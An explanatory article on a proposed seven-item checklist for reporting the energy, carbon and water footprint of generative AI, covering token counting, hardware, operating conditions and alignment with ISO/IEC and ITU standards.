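# A reporting checklist for the environmental footprint of generative AI, and how it fits ISO/IEC and ITU standards

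## What the checklist contains and what it is for

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. They run on specialised processors in data centres, which use electricity and often water for cooling. Manufacturing the equipment also causes emissions. Companies and researchers publish estimates of these impacts, usually as energy, carbon dioxide or water for one answer or for building one model. A reporting checklist lists the facts that must accompany such an estimate so that others can interpret it or compare it with another. In November 2025, three researchers at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in Korea proposed a checklist with seven items.

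Two figures from Google illustrate the need for a checklist. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) by one method and 0.10 Wh by another. The lower figure covers only the AI accelerators, the chips that do the model's calculations, and only in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. The higher figure covers all the data centres and adds the host computers' processors and memory, the idle machines held in reserve for peaks in traffic, and the buildings' cooling and power losses.

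Neither number is wrong, but a reader who sees "0.10 Wh" in one article and "0.24 Wh" in another, without the explanation, may conclude that one assistant is more than twice as efficient as the other. Results also vary by method for models that outsiders can test. For the open model Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), Elsworth and colleagues found that one measurement method gave about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and another about 3,600, or 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt.

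### The seven items

The proposal comes from Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, a scoping review, which is a survey that maps what kinds of work exist on a subject. They covered publications up to 31 October 2025 and state that they did not select them systematically. Their conclusion sets out four directions for future research. Under the first, standard methods and more transparency, they call for a checklist aligned with the standards work under way at ISO/IEC and ITU, and in a single sentence they list what it "may include":

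1. The task and its modality, meaning the kind of content involved (text, images, video).
2. The number of tokens in the prompt and in the output. Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes.
3. The hardware.
4. The operating conditions, for instance how many requests a machine handles at once.
5. The tools and techniques of measurement.
6. The system boundary, which is the statement of which equipment, processes and life cycle stages are in the figure.
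7. The units of the results.

The glosses above are additions; Kim and colleagues give little more than the names. They provide no fields to fill in, no thresholds, and no rule for what to do when a value is missing. The checklist is more a proposal than a finished tool, and two people could follow it in good faith and produce reports that differ a good deal in detail.

The same review's calculation chapter goes further. It lists as essential which components the measurement covered, at what layer and interval the reporter took the readings, and where the values for carbon intensity and data centre overhead came from. It also calls for uncertainties where possible, and for separate figures for operational emissions (from running equipment) and embodied emissions (from making and disposing of it). Little of this appears by name in the seven items. Carbon intensity, the grams of CO2-equivalent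 emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, has no item of its own, although it is needed to convert energy use into emissions. A careful reporter will therefore use the calculation chapter to decide what to report under each item.

Keeping the items separate matters because a single difference in reported energy use can fall under more than one of them. Google's result was 0.24 Wh per prompt for the full stack and 0.10 Wh for the processors alone. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the boundary, but the lower figure covers only the best-performing data centres. Across the whole fleet, the accelerators alone used 0.14 Wh per prompt. So 0.04 Wh of the difference comes from the choice of data centres and belongs under operating conditions (item 4), and the remaining 0.10 Wh belongs under the boundary (item 6).

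### Training, inference and the basic arithmetic

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on large amounts of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A developer trains a given model once or a few times, but a popular service performs inference many millions of times a day, so which uses more energy depends on how many people use the model. Kim and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's data centres that attributed 65 per cent of the emissions of language and recommendation models to inference and 35 per cent to training. They argue that researchers have studied training far more than inference. Their checklist focuses more on inference, and includes items such as the number of prompt and output tokens, which describe an answer rather than a training run.

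For text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Prompt tokens are the model's input, and generated tokens are its answer. Some models also produce thinking tokens, which contain intermediate reasoning and use energy even if the user never sees them.

Two formulas connect these activities to a footprint:

energy = power × runtime × PUE

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Power is the average draw of the computing equipment, and runtime is how long the job lasts. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.2 means cooling and power losses add a fifth to the equipment's energy use.

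Take a server that draws 5 kW for one hour in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, on a grid that emits 400 g of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. The energy is 5 × 1 × 1.2 = 6 kWh and the emissions are 6 × 400 = 2,400 g. If the server answered 20,000 requests in that hour, each one cost 0.3 Wh and 0.12 g. Now suppose that the reporter metered only the accelerators, which drew 3 kW of the 5, and left out the PUE: the result is 0.15 Wh per request. Or suppose that only 5,000 requests arrived and the draw stayed the same. Then each cost 1.2 Wh. (In practice the draw falls somewhat when there is less work, but usually not in proportion.)

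So the same machine in the same building can yield 0.15, 0.3 or 1.2 Wh without any arithmetic error. Hardware, measuring tools and boundary determine the power figure, while task, token counts and operating conditions determine the runtime and how many requests share it. Most of the checklist is an inventory of these choices.

The formulas leave out everything that happens before a server is switched on and after it is scrapped. Life cycle assessment (LCA) covers a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal, including water, toxicity and land use as well as climate. Kim and colleagues regard a carbon footprint as an LCA limited to one impact, and say it is common to start with the footprint and extend it when needed. Emissions from sources other than electricity can be material. For the median Gemini prompt, Elsworth and colleagues calculated 0.023 g of CO2-equivalent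 from electricity, based on the energy contracts Google has bought, and another 0.010 g from direct emissions and the embodied emissions of the hardware.

An LCA also needs a functional unit, a quantified service, such as one answer of a stated length, to which the assessor relates all impacts. The checklist does not use the term, but its first two items, task and token counts, come close to defining one.

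### Earlier calls for reporting

Requests of this kind go back to at least 2019. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) asked researchers to report training time and computing resources. It used the same arithmetic to estimate that one training run of the language model BERT, on 64 graphics processors (GPUs) and their host machines drawing about 12 kW for 79 hours at a PUE of 1.58, used 1,507 kWh and emitted 1,438 pounds (652 kg) of CO2-equivalent. *Energy Usage Reports* (Lottick, Susai and colleagues, 2019) offered software that writes an energy and emissions report automatically, and proposed making such reports a standard part of holding algorithms to account. *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (Henderson, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced another tracking tool and examined 100 randomly chosen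 papers from the 2019 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 46 named the hardware, 45 gave some measure of runtime, 1 measured energy and none gave carbon. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) again recommended that papers state emissions explicitly, so that researchers would compete on more than model quality.

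Most of this work concerned training, and one finding shows why outsiders' estimates are a poor substitute for a developer's own report. In 2021, according to Kim and colleagues, a Google team compared published estimates with measurements from its data centres and found that some estimates were up to 80 times too high. Strubell and colleagues had also shown how much a report can leave out. Training one of their own models took 120 GPU-hours, but the whole project, with its 4,789 training jobs, took 239,942.

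### Who would use such a report

Developers would complete the checklist, and they could use it to compare their own results over time. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, a comparison that is meaningful only because they kept the method the same. Researchers need the same details to reproduce a result or compare two models.

A firm that buys an AI service has to estimate the supplier's emissions as part of its own supply chain accounting, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) provides a framework for doing this. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting, modelled on financial accounts, to benefit investors, regulators and the public.

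The buyer wants a figure per request to multiply by its own usage, while the regulator may want the total for a model. The checklist suits the buyer better because it covers token counts but not the service's yearly number of requests.

### What it means to align with a standard

Kim and colleagues want the checklist to fit the work of international standards bodies. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish jointly on information technology. ITU (the International Telecommunication Union) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and ITU-T is its standards arm. Much was still missing when the three researchers wrote. ITU's *Do we know how to measure AI’s environmental impact?*, a summary of a working group's report from July 2025, lists a lack of standard definitions, reporting units and evaluation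 frameworks among the gaps. In February 2026 ITU approved Recommendation L.1801, *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems*, which applies LCA to AI.

How closely a checklist can "align" with a document depends on the kind of document. ISO/IEC (2021) define the kinds in their drafting rules, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2*. An International Standard gives rules, guidelines or characteristics on which the participants have reached consensus. A Technical Specification may also contain requirements, but ISO or IEC publish it when the subject is still developing or participants have not yet reached consensus, and it may later become a full standard. A Technical Report collects information, such as a survey or an account of the state of the art, and cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions.

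Within a document, "shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that anyone claiming conformance must meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without excluding others. Informative elements give context or help the reader understand, and set no rules. A requirement binds only those who choose to claim conformance, unless a law or contract refers to the document.

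ITU says its Recommendations are likewise non-mandatory until countries adopt them in national law. The name can confuse newcomers, because an ITU-T Recommendation is a whole normative document, the counterpart of a standard, whereas a recommendation in the ISO/IEC sense is a single sentence containing "should". Supplements and appendices to ITU-T Recommendations are non-normative.

The ISO/IEC document on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, TR 20226:2025, is a Technical Report, so a reporter using the checklist can adopt its vocabulary and metrics but cannot conform to it, though it is meaningful to claim conformance to L.1801.

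It also suggests how far the seven items are from being a standard. "The report shall state the number of prompt tokens" would pass as a requirement because an outsider can check the number against a log, but "the report shall state the operating conditions" would not pass until someone decides which conditions must be included.

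## Recording the task and counting the tokens

The checklist begins with the task because every energy figure is a figure per something: per answer, per image, per thousand prompts. That something is the functional unit, and a complete one answers four questions. What does the system do, how much of it, for how long, and how well? "One answer" settles very little of this. "One 300-word summary of a ten-page contract, good enough for a lawyer to use uncorrected" settles everything except duration, which hardly matters for a single summary. It does matter for a service that a firm means to run for a year, because the period fixes how many requests there will be. (ITU-T L.1801 offers example units for AI systems.)

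Items 1 and 2 record what the system did and, at least for text, how much of it. Neither records how well the system did it, which is a serious omission.

Much of the disagreement between published figures disappears once the units match. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of inference energy, lists 33 for a short chat answer. After Bahi adjusts them to a common system boundary, they still range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100. The five that describe the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large commercial service, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The lowest of the 33 is for a small open model, and the highest is a 2023 estimate built on early analyst assumptions.

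The quantities that fix "how much" depend on the modality:

| Task | State under item 1 | Count under item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text and code | Kind of task, language, thinking on or off | Fresh prompt, cached, generated and thinking tokens; any cap on output |
| Questions about images or video | What the user asks | Number, resolution and length of the files; tokens the model makes from them |
| Generated images | New image or edit | Width and height, sampling steps, images per request |
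| Audio | Transcription, speech or music | Seconds in and out, sample rate |
| Generated video | New clip or edit | Seconds, resolution, frame rate, sampling steps, discarded clips |
| Agents | The goal, the tools, the test of success | Model calls, tool calls and retries per finished task; tokens summed over all calls |

### Why a generated token costs more than a prompt token

A language model processes all the tokens in a prompt together, then generates the answer one token at a time, with a pass through the whole model for each. A model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 16 GB. To process a 1,000-token prompt, the processor fetches those 16 GB from memory roughly once and applies each parameter to all 1,000 tokens. To generate 1,000 tokens for the same user, it fetches them 1,000 times, or 16 TB in total.

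The arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting for memory, which saves little power. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text as input and run on small devices, found that average power stayed constant across inputs, while a generated token took about ten times as long as a prompt token. A generated token therefore used about ten times as much energy.

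The gap can be far wider on a data centre GPU. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, gave two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters prompts of 256 to about 131,000 tokens. They measured the GPU's energy use with an output of one token, to isolate the reading of the prompt, then with an output of 128 tokens, and took the difference as the energy used for generation. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, generating a token used about 850 times as much energy as reading a prompt token when the prompt was 1,000 tokens long, and about 750 times as much at 112,000. With a less optimised program the ratio was only 150 to 230, because that program used about nine times as much energy to read the prompt.

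But they ran one request at a time. A commercial server handles many requests in a batch and shares each fetch of the parameters among them, so each generated token takes much less energy. Other published ratios are far smaller. Ruf and Detyniecki cite a study that found 11 to 1, and one analyst's per-token factors in Bahi's database imply 5 to 1, though those factors are estimates. A reporter should therefore not use a ratio from one set-up to fill a gap in another.

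*The Real Cost of Context* (2026) points out that many studies count only generated tokens, and Kim and colleagues' formula for energy per token also divides by generated tokens alone. Leaving out prompt tokens matters little for a short question but distorts the result for a long document. If writing a token takes 750 times as much energy as reading one, reading a 112,000-token prompt takes about as much energy as writing a 150-token summary, so about half the energy goes into the prompt. If the ratio is 11 to 1, nearly all of it does. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) uses a cleaner method, dividing reading energy by prompt tokens and writing energy by generated tokens to give two separate figures.

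Generated tokens also differ from one another in energy use. To avoid repeating work, the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which it reads for each new token. The cache grows as the answer does. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, let four models write up to 128,000 tokens and found that energy per token rose 2.0 to 4.9 times between the first 8,000 tokens and the last. Part of the rise occurs because the server runs out of memory for the caches and has to handle fewer requests at once. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found a smaller rise in models that write code, within outputs of 2,000 tokens or less.

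### Cached tokens and different tokenisers

Many requests start with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions or a document the user keeps asking about. A server can keep the key-value cache for that text and avoid most of the computation needed to process it again. Cached tokens still require a little computation, because the model uses them to generate each new token.

*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this with a formula derived from the computations a model performs and fitted to GPU measurements of 13 models. It compares an ordinary request with one from an agent, for which it cites a median prompt of 68,000 tokens, against roughly 750 to 1,050 before. The formula predicts that the agent's request uses 13.0 times as much energy, or 4.8 times as much when caching removes 93 per cent of the energy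 used to read the prompt. The formula has an average error of about 12 per cent overall and leaves out batching. An entry of "68,000 prompt tokens" is therefore incomplete unless the reporter also states how many came from the cache.

No provider discloses how much energy a cached token uses. According to Bahi, the climate analyst Zeke Hausfather had to assume a range of 1 to 25 per cent of the energy of a fresh prompt token, and that assumption accounts for most of the spread in his estimates for coding agents.

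Token size also varies between models. A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, and each model family has its own, with a different vocabulary. Suppose model A cuts a report into 1,000 tokens and uses 0.30 J per token, while model B cuts the same report into 1,300 tokens and uses 0.25 J per token. Model B uses 17 per cent less energy per token but 8 per cent more for the whole report (325 J against 300 J). The difference in token counts tends to be larger for languages that were rare in the text used to build the vocabulary. A reporter can deal with this by naming the tokeniser and adding a count that does not depend on it, such as words or characters.

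### Thinking tokens

Published estimates of how much reasoning increases a model's resource use range from a factor of under 4 to over 70, and most of the difference comes from how the comparisons were designed.

Dauner and Socher (2025), in *Energy costs of communicating with AI*, gave 14 language models 1,000 questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test, using one type of GPU. Kim and colleagues report that emissions in this study ranged from 27.7 g of CO2-equivalent per 1,000 prompts for Qwen 7B to 2,042.4 g, or 74 times as much, for the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The number of generated tokens and the depth of reasoning were the strongest predictors of emissions. The 74-fold difference reflects model size as well as reasoning, because this version of DeepSeek-R1 is ten times as large as Qwen 7B.

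Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, metered 46 models on seven tasks. With reasoning on, models answering hard problems wrote 6,988 tokens and used 4,625 J per response on average. In ordinary conversation with reasoning off, they wrote 717 tokens and used 184 J, so energy per response differed by a factor of 25. For Qwen 3 32B, which can run with reasoning on or off, the factor was 23, though the questions still differed between the two tasks.

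Yang and Armour ran 44 pairs of tests, each with the same model, hardware and seven benchmarks, with thinking on in one run and off in the other. The runs with thinking on used about 3.7 times as much energy on average. The factor would probably be higher without the cap they set on answer length, which thinking models hit more often. All these results are sound, but a headline could present any of them as the effect of reasoning on energy use. A report can prevent this by stating the task, the model and the thinking setting for both sides of a comparison.

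Thinking tokens are also easy to miscount because many services hide them. If a GPU uses 900 J to generate 2,700 hidden thinking tokens and a 300-token answer, it uses 0.3 J per token. A developer who divides by only the visible tokens would report 3 J per token. An outsider who multiplies a benchmark figure of 0.3 J per token by the 300 visible tokens would estimate 90 J, a tenth of the energy actually used. Some commercial interfaces return the number of thinking tokens even when they withhold the text.

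### Images, audio and video

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it over many sampling steps. Each step runs the whole model, so the number of steps can affect energy use more than the model's size does. Chung and colleagues found that Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps instead of 28. Energy per image varied 20-fold across the models they tested. They used each model's default settings, but users can often change these, so the model's name alone does not identify the workload.

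For video, the task record also includes the clip's length, resolution and frame rate. A five-second clip has 120 frames at 24 frames per second and 80 at 16. The clips that Chung and colleagues metered used between 26 kJ and 1.16 MJ (about 7 and 320 Wh). HunyuanVideo used the most, for a clip of 129 frames at 720p. Bahi gives a wider range for "one short video clip", from 4.3 to 944 Wh, with a reference value of 124 Wh. Energy "per video" therefore means very little without these specifications.

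Even a well-specified clip may be the wrong reporting unit for the user. Carbon Trust's *New report explores path to better understand and manage AI video emissions*, which summarises a study for broadcasters and streaming companies, gives a life-cycle footprint of about 50 to 100 g of CO2-equivalent for one 5.4-second clip at 720p on the US grid. In the study's film-production case, the makers of a streaming series generated more than 2,000 clips to get one short scene. If each clip had that footprint, the scene's total would be 100 to 200 kg, and a report per clip would show the studio only about a two-thousandth of it.

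A language model can also take images and video as input, which it turns into tokens. A larger picture can therefore mean a longer prompt, but the token count does not account for the whole effect on energy use. In three sizes of one model family, Chung and colleagues found that energy per token was 1.1 to 5.2 times as high with image inputs as with text, and 1.3 to 15 times as high with video inputs. For the smallest model, the host computer's processor took so long to prepare the files that the GPU was partly idle.

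There is little evidence on audio. Kim and colleagues compare only text, images and video, and none of Bahi's 19 reference values concerns speech or music. By analogy with the other modalities, someone reporting an audio task would state the seconds of sound, the sample rate, and whether the model generates audio token by token, as a language model does, or refines it in steps.

### Agents

An agent is a model that plans, calls tools such as a search engine or a calculator, reads the results and decides when to stop. It may read and write dozens of times in response to one user prompt. Each tool call uses energy itself and adds its output to the next prompt, as *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) explains, so the prompts grow as the work proceeds. Bahi's reference value for one task delegated to a coding agent is 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. This is about 440 times the energy of a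 short chat answer, but the value comes from a single source that multiplied logged tokens by assumed factors.

*Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports direct measurements from 11,621 runs, mostly with small open models on three kinds of machine. In one school-level arithmetic problem, a single model call gave the right answer with 130 generated tokens and 142 J. An agent reached the same answer through a plan, two solutions and a final reply, with 778 tokens and 853 J. The agent used more energy because it made more calls, as no single call used an unusual amount.

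Failed attempts add to this. In another of their runs, the agent failed twice before it succeeded. The three attempts used 160, 167 and 159 J, or about 487 J in total over 21 model calls. Reporting the average per call would give 23 J, and reporting only the successful attempt would leave out two thirds of the energy.

In all 41 comparisons where an agent and a single model call each succeeded at least ten times, the agent used more energy per correct answer, from 1.84 to 51 times as much. But on a calculation that a single call to Mistral 7B got right only 3 times in 30, the agent passed the sum to a calculator and used 4 per cent as much energy per correct answer. The entry for an agent should therefore give the number of model calls, tool calls and retries, and the share of tasks it finished correctly.

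### Per token, per prompt or per finished task

Researchers disagree about which of these denominators a report should use. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) advocates energy per token. This unit adjusts for the length of the answer, so an engineer can compare two models or two chips on the same input. A buyer whose provider bills by the token also already has the counts.

Energy per token can favour long-winded answers. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) treats the energy of a request as a fixed amount plus an amount for each step. If these are 50 J and 0.5 J, an answer of 100 tokens uses 100 J, or 1 J per token, and an answer of 1,000 tokens uses 550 J, or 0.55 J per token. The longer answer looks almost twice as efficient but uses five and a half times the energy. A token count also cannot replace an energy measurement. When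 Yang and Armour ranked models by the number of tokens they generated, the order was wrong for 18 to 24 per cent of pairs, and two models with nearly identical counts differed 23-fold in energy.

Google reports its Gemini figure as energy per prompt. This unit is the easiest for the public to understand, and it suits a buyer who knows only the number of requests. But a prompt has no fixed size. The unit covers both a chat reply and a reasoned solution, despite the 25-fold gap between them, as well as an agent's whole afternoon of work.

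The case for counting finished tasks is that people use these systems to get something done, and that failed attempts cost energy too. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, put this in a formula. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, then

energy per finished task = energy of an average success + energy of an average failure × (1 − p) / p

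At a success rate p of 1/2, each finished task includes the energy of one failed attempt on average, and at p = 1/4 it includes three. The study measured energy per finished task for agents doing 29 coding and data tasks with two versions of the same model, one storing its parameters in about 4 bits each and the other in about 8. The 4-bit version used 6 to 16 per cent less energy per token on average. In one database query, it saved 14 per cent per token but needed 59 per cent more tokens, so it used 29 per cent more energy per finished task, even though both versions succeeded every time. In the worst case it used 3.5 times as much. Such reversals stood out clearly from random variation on only three tasks in each of the three main experiments, so choosing the version that used less energy per token was usually not a mistake.

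To count finished tasks, someone must decide what "finished" means, including how good the output has to be. Code is easier to judge because a tester can run it. For open-ended text, Panigrahy and colleagues check only that the output has the required length, terms and script, not that it is accurate. Completion is a poor substitute for success. In a test of tool use, one of their models completed every conversation but passed none of the benchmark's checks, so its energy per completed goal looked reasonable while its energy per successful goal was undefined.

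Energy per correct answer can also make a bad model look good. If one model uses 1 Wh per attempt and is right one time in five, and another uses 6 Wh and is always right, the first uses 5 Wh per correct answer and the second uses 6 Wh. The first looks more efficient, although four out of five of its answers are wrong and the user may not know which. Yang and Armour keep score and energy separate for this reason. Their results show that there is often no trade-off between the two. For example, a thinking model that scored 77.6 on their tests used 27 times the GPU energy of a non-thinking one that scored 79.5.

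Even the score depends on the cap on output length, which reports tend to omit. If a model reaches the cap before it states its answer, the answer counts as wrong. In Yang and Armour's tests, switching thinking on raised the share of truncated answers from 3 to 17 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of four models in a mathematics competition test with a cap of 32,000 tokens and first with the largest cap.

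If a report gives the energy per attempt, the token counts by type, the success rate and the test used to measure it, and the output cap, a reader can work out the energy per token or per finished task, so the report does not have to choose one denominator. If it gives only one ratio, the reader cannot work out the others.

### Averages, medians and the long tail

Requests to a general-purpose assistant vary widely in size, so the choice of average matters. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 90 short questions use 0.2 Wh each, nine reasoning problems use 3 Wh each and one agent task uses 150 Wh. The total is 195 Wh and the mean is 1.95 Wh, but the median is 0.2 Wh. Multiplying the median by 100 gives 20 Wh, about a tenth of the actual total.

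Multiplying the mean by the number of requests gives the right total, but the mean of 1.95 Wh is misleading because no request used close to that amount and a single request used 77 per cent of the energy. Bahi's example of a day's use is similarly skewed. Twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task use 176 Wh in total, and the agent task uses 85 per cent of it. A report on mixed traffic should therefore give the total, the number of requests, the mean, the median and the share of energy used by the largest requests. Separate figures for chat, reasoning and agents are better still.

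A median energy figure should also come with token counts. Google's 0.24 Wh is the median for one month of Gemini text prompts. A law firm that sends 10,000-token contracts and a shop whose customers ask about opening hours cannot both apply it to their own use, and neither can adjust it without knowing how many tokens the median prompt and its answer contained. The median token count may not come from the same request as the median energy, so it is more useful to report the token counts of requests near the energy median.

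## Recording the hardware and the operating conditions

Energy use can differ even when the task and token counts are the same. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on an NVIDIA H100 data centre GPU. Requests used 0.12 Wh each on average when the software answered them one after another, and 0.0096 Wh, about a twelfth as much, when a server program worked on many at once.

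Items 3 and 4 of the checklist should record what differed between two such runs. The fields below are additions.

### The hardware

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Accelerator | Maker, model, and number of chips that run one copy of the AI model |
| Memory | Gigabytes per chip |
| Host | Processor model, number of cores, main memory |
| Server type | Chips per server, or the name of the rented cloud machine |
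| Interconnect | The links between chips and between servers |
| Power cap | Any limit the operator has set, and the maker's rated maximum |
| Location | Data centre, office server, laptop or phone |

Chip generation affects energy use, but no single factor converts an H100 figure into one for its successor, the B200. Chung and colleagues compared the two chips in 72 language model tests where both had to meet the same speed requirement. The B200 used less energy in 63 of them, with a median saving of 35 per cent and a maximum of 82 per cent. The median saving was 15 per cent for images and 4 per cent for video. Under the strictest speed requirement, the H100 sometimes used less energy, because several H100s working in parallel could handle larger batches than one or two B200s.

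Adding chips can raise or lower the energy used per token. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, nearly fills the 80 GB of memory on one H100, leaving room for only 64 requests at a time. Two H100s could handle 2,048 requests, and the minimum energy per token fell by 68 per cent. One B200 has 180 GB and had room for 3,072 requests, so a second B200 only added the overhead of passing data between chips.

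Rated maximum power is no substitute for measured power. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* that multiplying rated power by running time overstated energy use by a factor of up to 4.1. Chips draw far less than their maximum when generating text but come close to it when generating images, so a power cap may slow an image service without affecting a chatbot.

### The operating conditions

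| Condition | What to write | Usual effect on energy per request |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name and date; total and active parameters | Rises with the parameters in use |
| Precision | Bits per parameter and number format | Fewer bits help on a busy chip and can hurt on a quiet one |
| Serving software | Program, version, main settings | Can differ several-fold |
| Batch size | Average and maximum number of requests in progress | Falls steeply with size, then levels off |
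| Request rate | Requests per second, and how evenly they arrive | Limits how full the batches get |
| Latency target | Permitted wait for the first token and for each later one | Rises as the target tightens |
| Utilisation | Share of the chips' capacity in use over the period | Rises as utilisation falls |
| Caching | Share of prompt tokens read from the cache | Falls with the share |
| Speculative decoding | The draft model, and the share of its guesses accepted | Falls if most guesses are right |
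| Reserve capacity | Machines on standby for peaks and failures | Adds a fixed amount, if the boundary includes it |

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three of four drafted tokens and adds one of its own, that pass has produced four tokens. If it rejects them all, the work of drafting them is wasted.

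### Batching

Batching has the largest effect of these conditions because much of a server's power is a fixed cost. Delavande and colleagues put the H100's draw at about 120 W even when it is doing nothing. Requests in a batch also share each fetch of the model's parameters. If requests overlap, then

energy per request = power × time per request ÷ requests in progress

Suppose a chip draws 300 W while it works on a single request for 10 seconds, using 3,000 J. With 16 requests in progress, the chip draws 500 W and each request takes 12 seconds, so each uses 500 × 12 ÷ 16 = 375 J. With 64 in progress, it draws 650 W and each request takes 20 seconds and uses 203 J. Going from 1 request to 16 cuts the energy per request eightfold, while going from 16 to 64 cuts it by less than half and makes users wait 8 seconds longer. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

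Chung and colleagues found that energy per token fell by a factor of three to five as batches grew. For a coding model on one B200, it stopped falling at batches of around 512 requests. For DeepSeek R1, a much larger model on eight B200s, it was still falling when memory ran out.

The twelvefold saving that Delavande and colleagues found is larger partly because they started from one request at a time, and partly because the server program was better optimised in other ways. They also report a further fall to 0.0011 Wh, which they present as a hundredfold saving, when requests arrived exactly 500 milliseconds apart. That figure is hard to accept, because a chip that idles at 120 W uses 60 J, or 0.017 Wh, in half a second, which is 15 times what they attribute to an entire request. Some of the energy is probably missing from the count. It is still reasonable to expect a steady stream of requests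 to keep a server busier than an irregular one.

Outsiders who estimate the energy use of commercial services have to guess the batch size. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) assumes 8, on the grounds that providers typically batch 4 to 16 requests. In its sensitivity test for GPT-4o, a batch of 4 gave significantly higher estimates and a batch of 16 notably lower ones. The study supplies 91 of the 134 estimates in Bahi's database, so its assumption has spread widely. If commercial services run batches anywhere near the hundreds that Chung and colleagues used, the study's estimates are too high.

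"Batch size" can mean the maximum that the operator has configured or the average number of requests in progress, and a server configured for 512 may average 40 at night. The batching method also matters. In static batching, a group of requests starts together, and the software pads the shorter prompts to match the longest. Delavande and colleagues found that the energy for reading each real prompt token then rose with batch size, because the chip was also processing the padding. In continuous batching, which production servers use, a new request joins as soon as there is room. A report should therefore give the average and maximum batch size and the batching method.

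### Speed, precision and software

A latency target limits batch size, because each user's text arrives more slowly as the batch grows. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Chung and colleagues considered a chatbot that has 100 milliseconds to produce each token, or about 7.5 words a second, which is faster than most people read. The most energy-efficient set-up for Llama 3.1 8B within that limit used 44 per cent less energy per answer than the fastest set-up. For an image generator with a five-second limit, the saving was 21 per cent. If a provider sells a "fast" tier of the same model, that tier probably uses more energy per answer, and a single average for both tiers would hide the difference.

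The effect of precision on energy use depends on batch size. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data to move, but Chung and colleagues found that it often increased energy use. At batches of 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, with a median of 30 per cent more. At batches of 65 to 256, they used less in 11 of 12, with a median of 11 per cent less. The 8-bit format requires extra conversion steps, so it saves energy only when the chip has enough other work. Delavande and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect with single requests, where a different 8-bit format used two to three times as much energy per generated token as 32-bit numbers. The entry "8-bit" is therefore too vague without the name of the format.

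The version of the software can matter as much as which software is used. When Chung and colleagues tested Qwen 3 Coder 480B, a limitation in the serving program vLLM forced the 8-bit version of the model to divide its work among the GPUs less evenly than the 16-bit version. Some GPUs waited for others, and the 8-bit version used more energy at every batch size. A later release of vLLM might reverse that result with no change to the model or the chips.

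The parameter count in a model's name can also be a misleading guide to its energy use, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The Qwen 3 version with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the ordinary version with 32 billion.

### Two benchmark designs

Benchmarks have to choose operating conditions too, and the two best-known ones for open models chose very differently.

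AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce, keeps its test conditions as uniform as possible. It sends each model 1,000 queries, one at a time, on H100 GPUs and repeats the test ten times. The score counts only GPU energy. Text models run at 16-bit precision and are grouped into three classes by the hardware they need. Within each class, models are rated from one to five stars. Fortune (2025) reported that the December 2025 update covered 40 open models and found that reasoning models used, on average, 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning or with it switched off.

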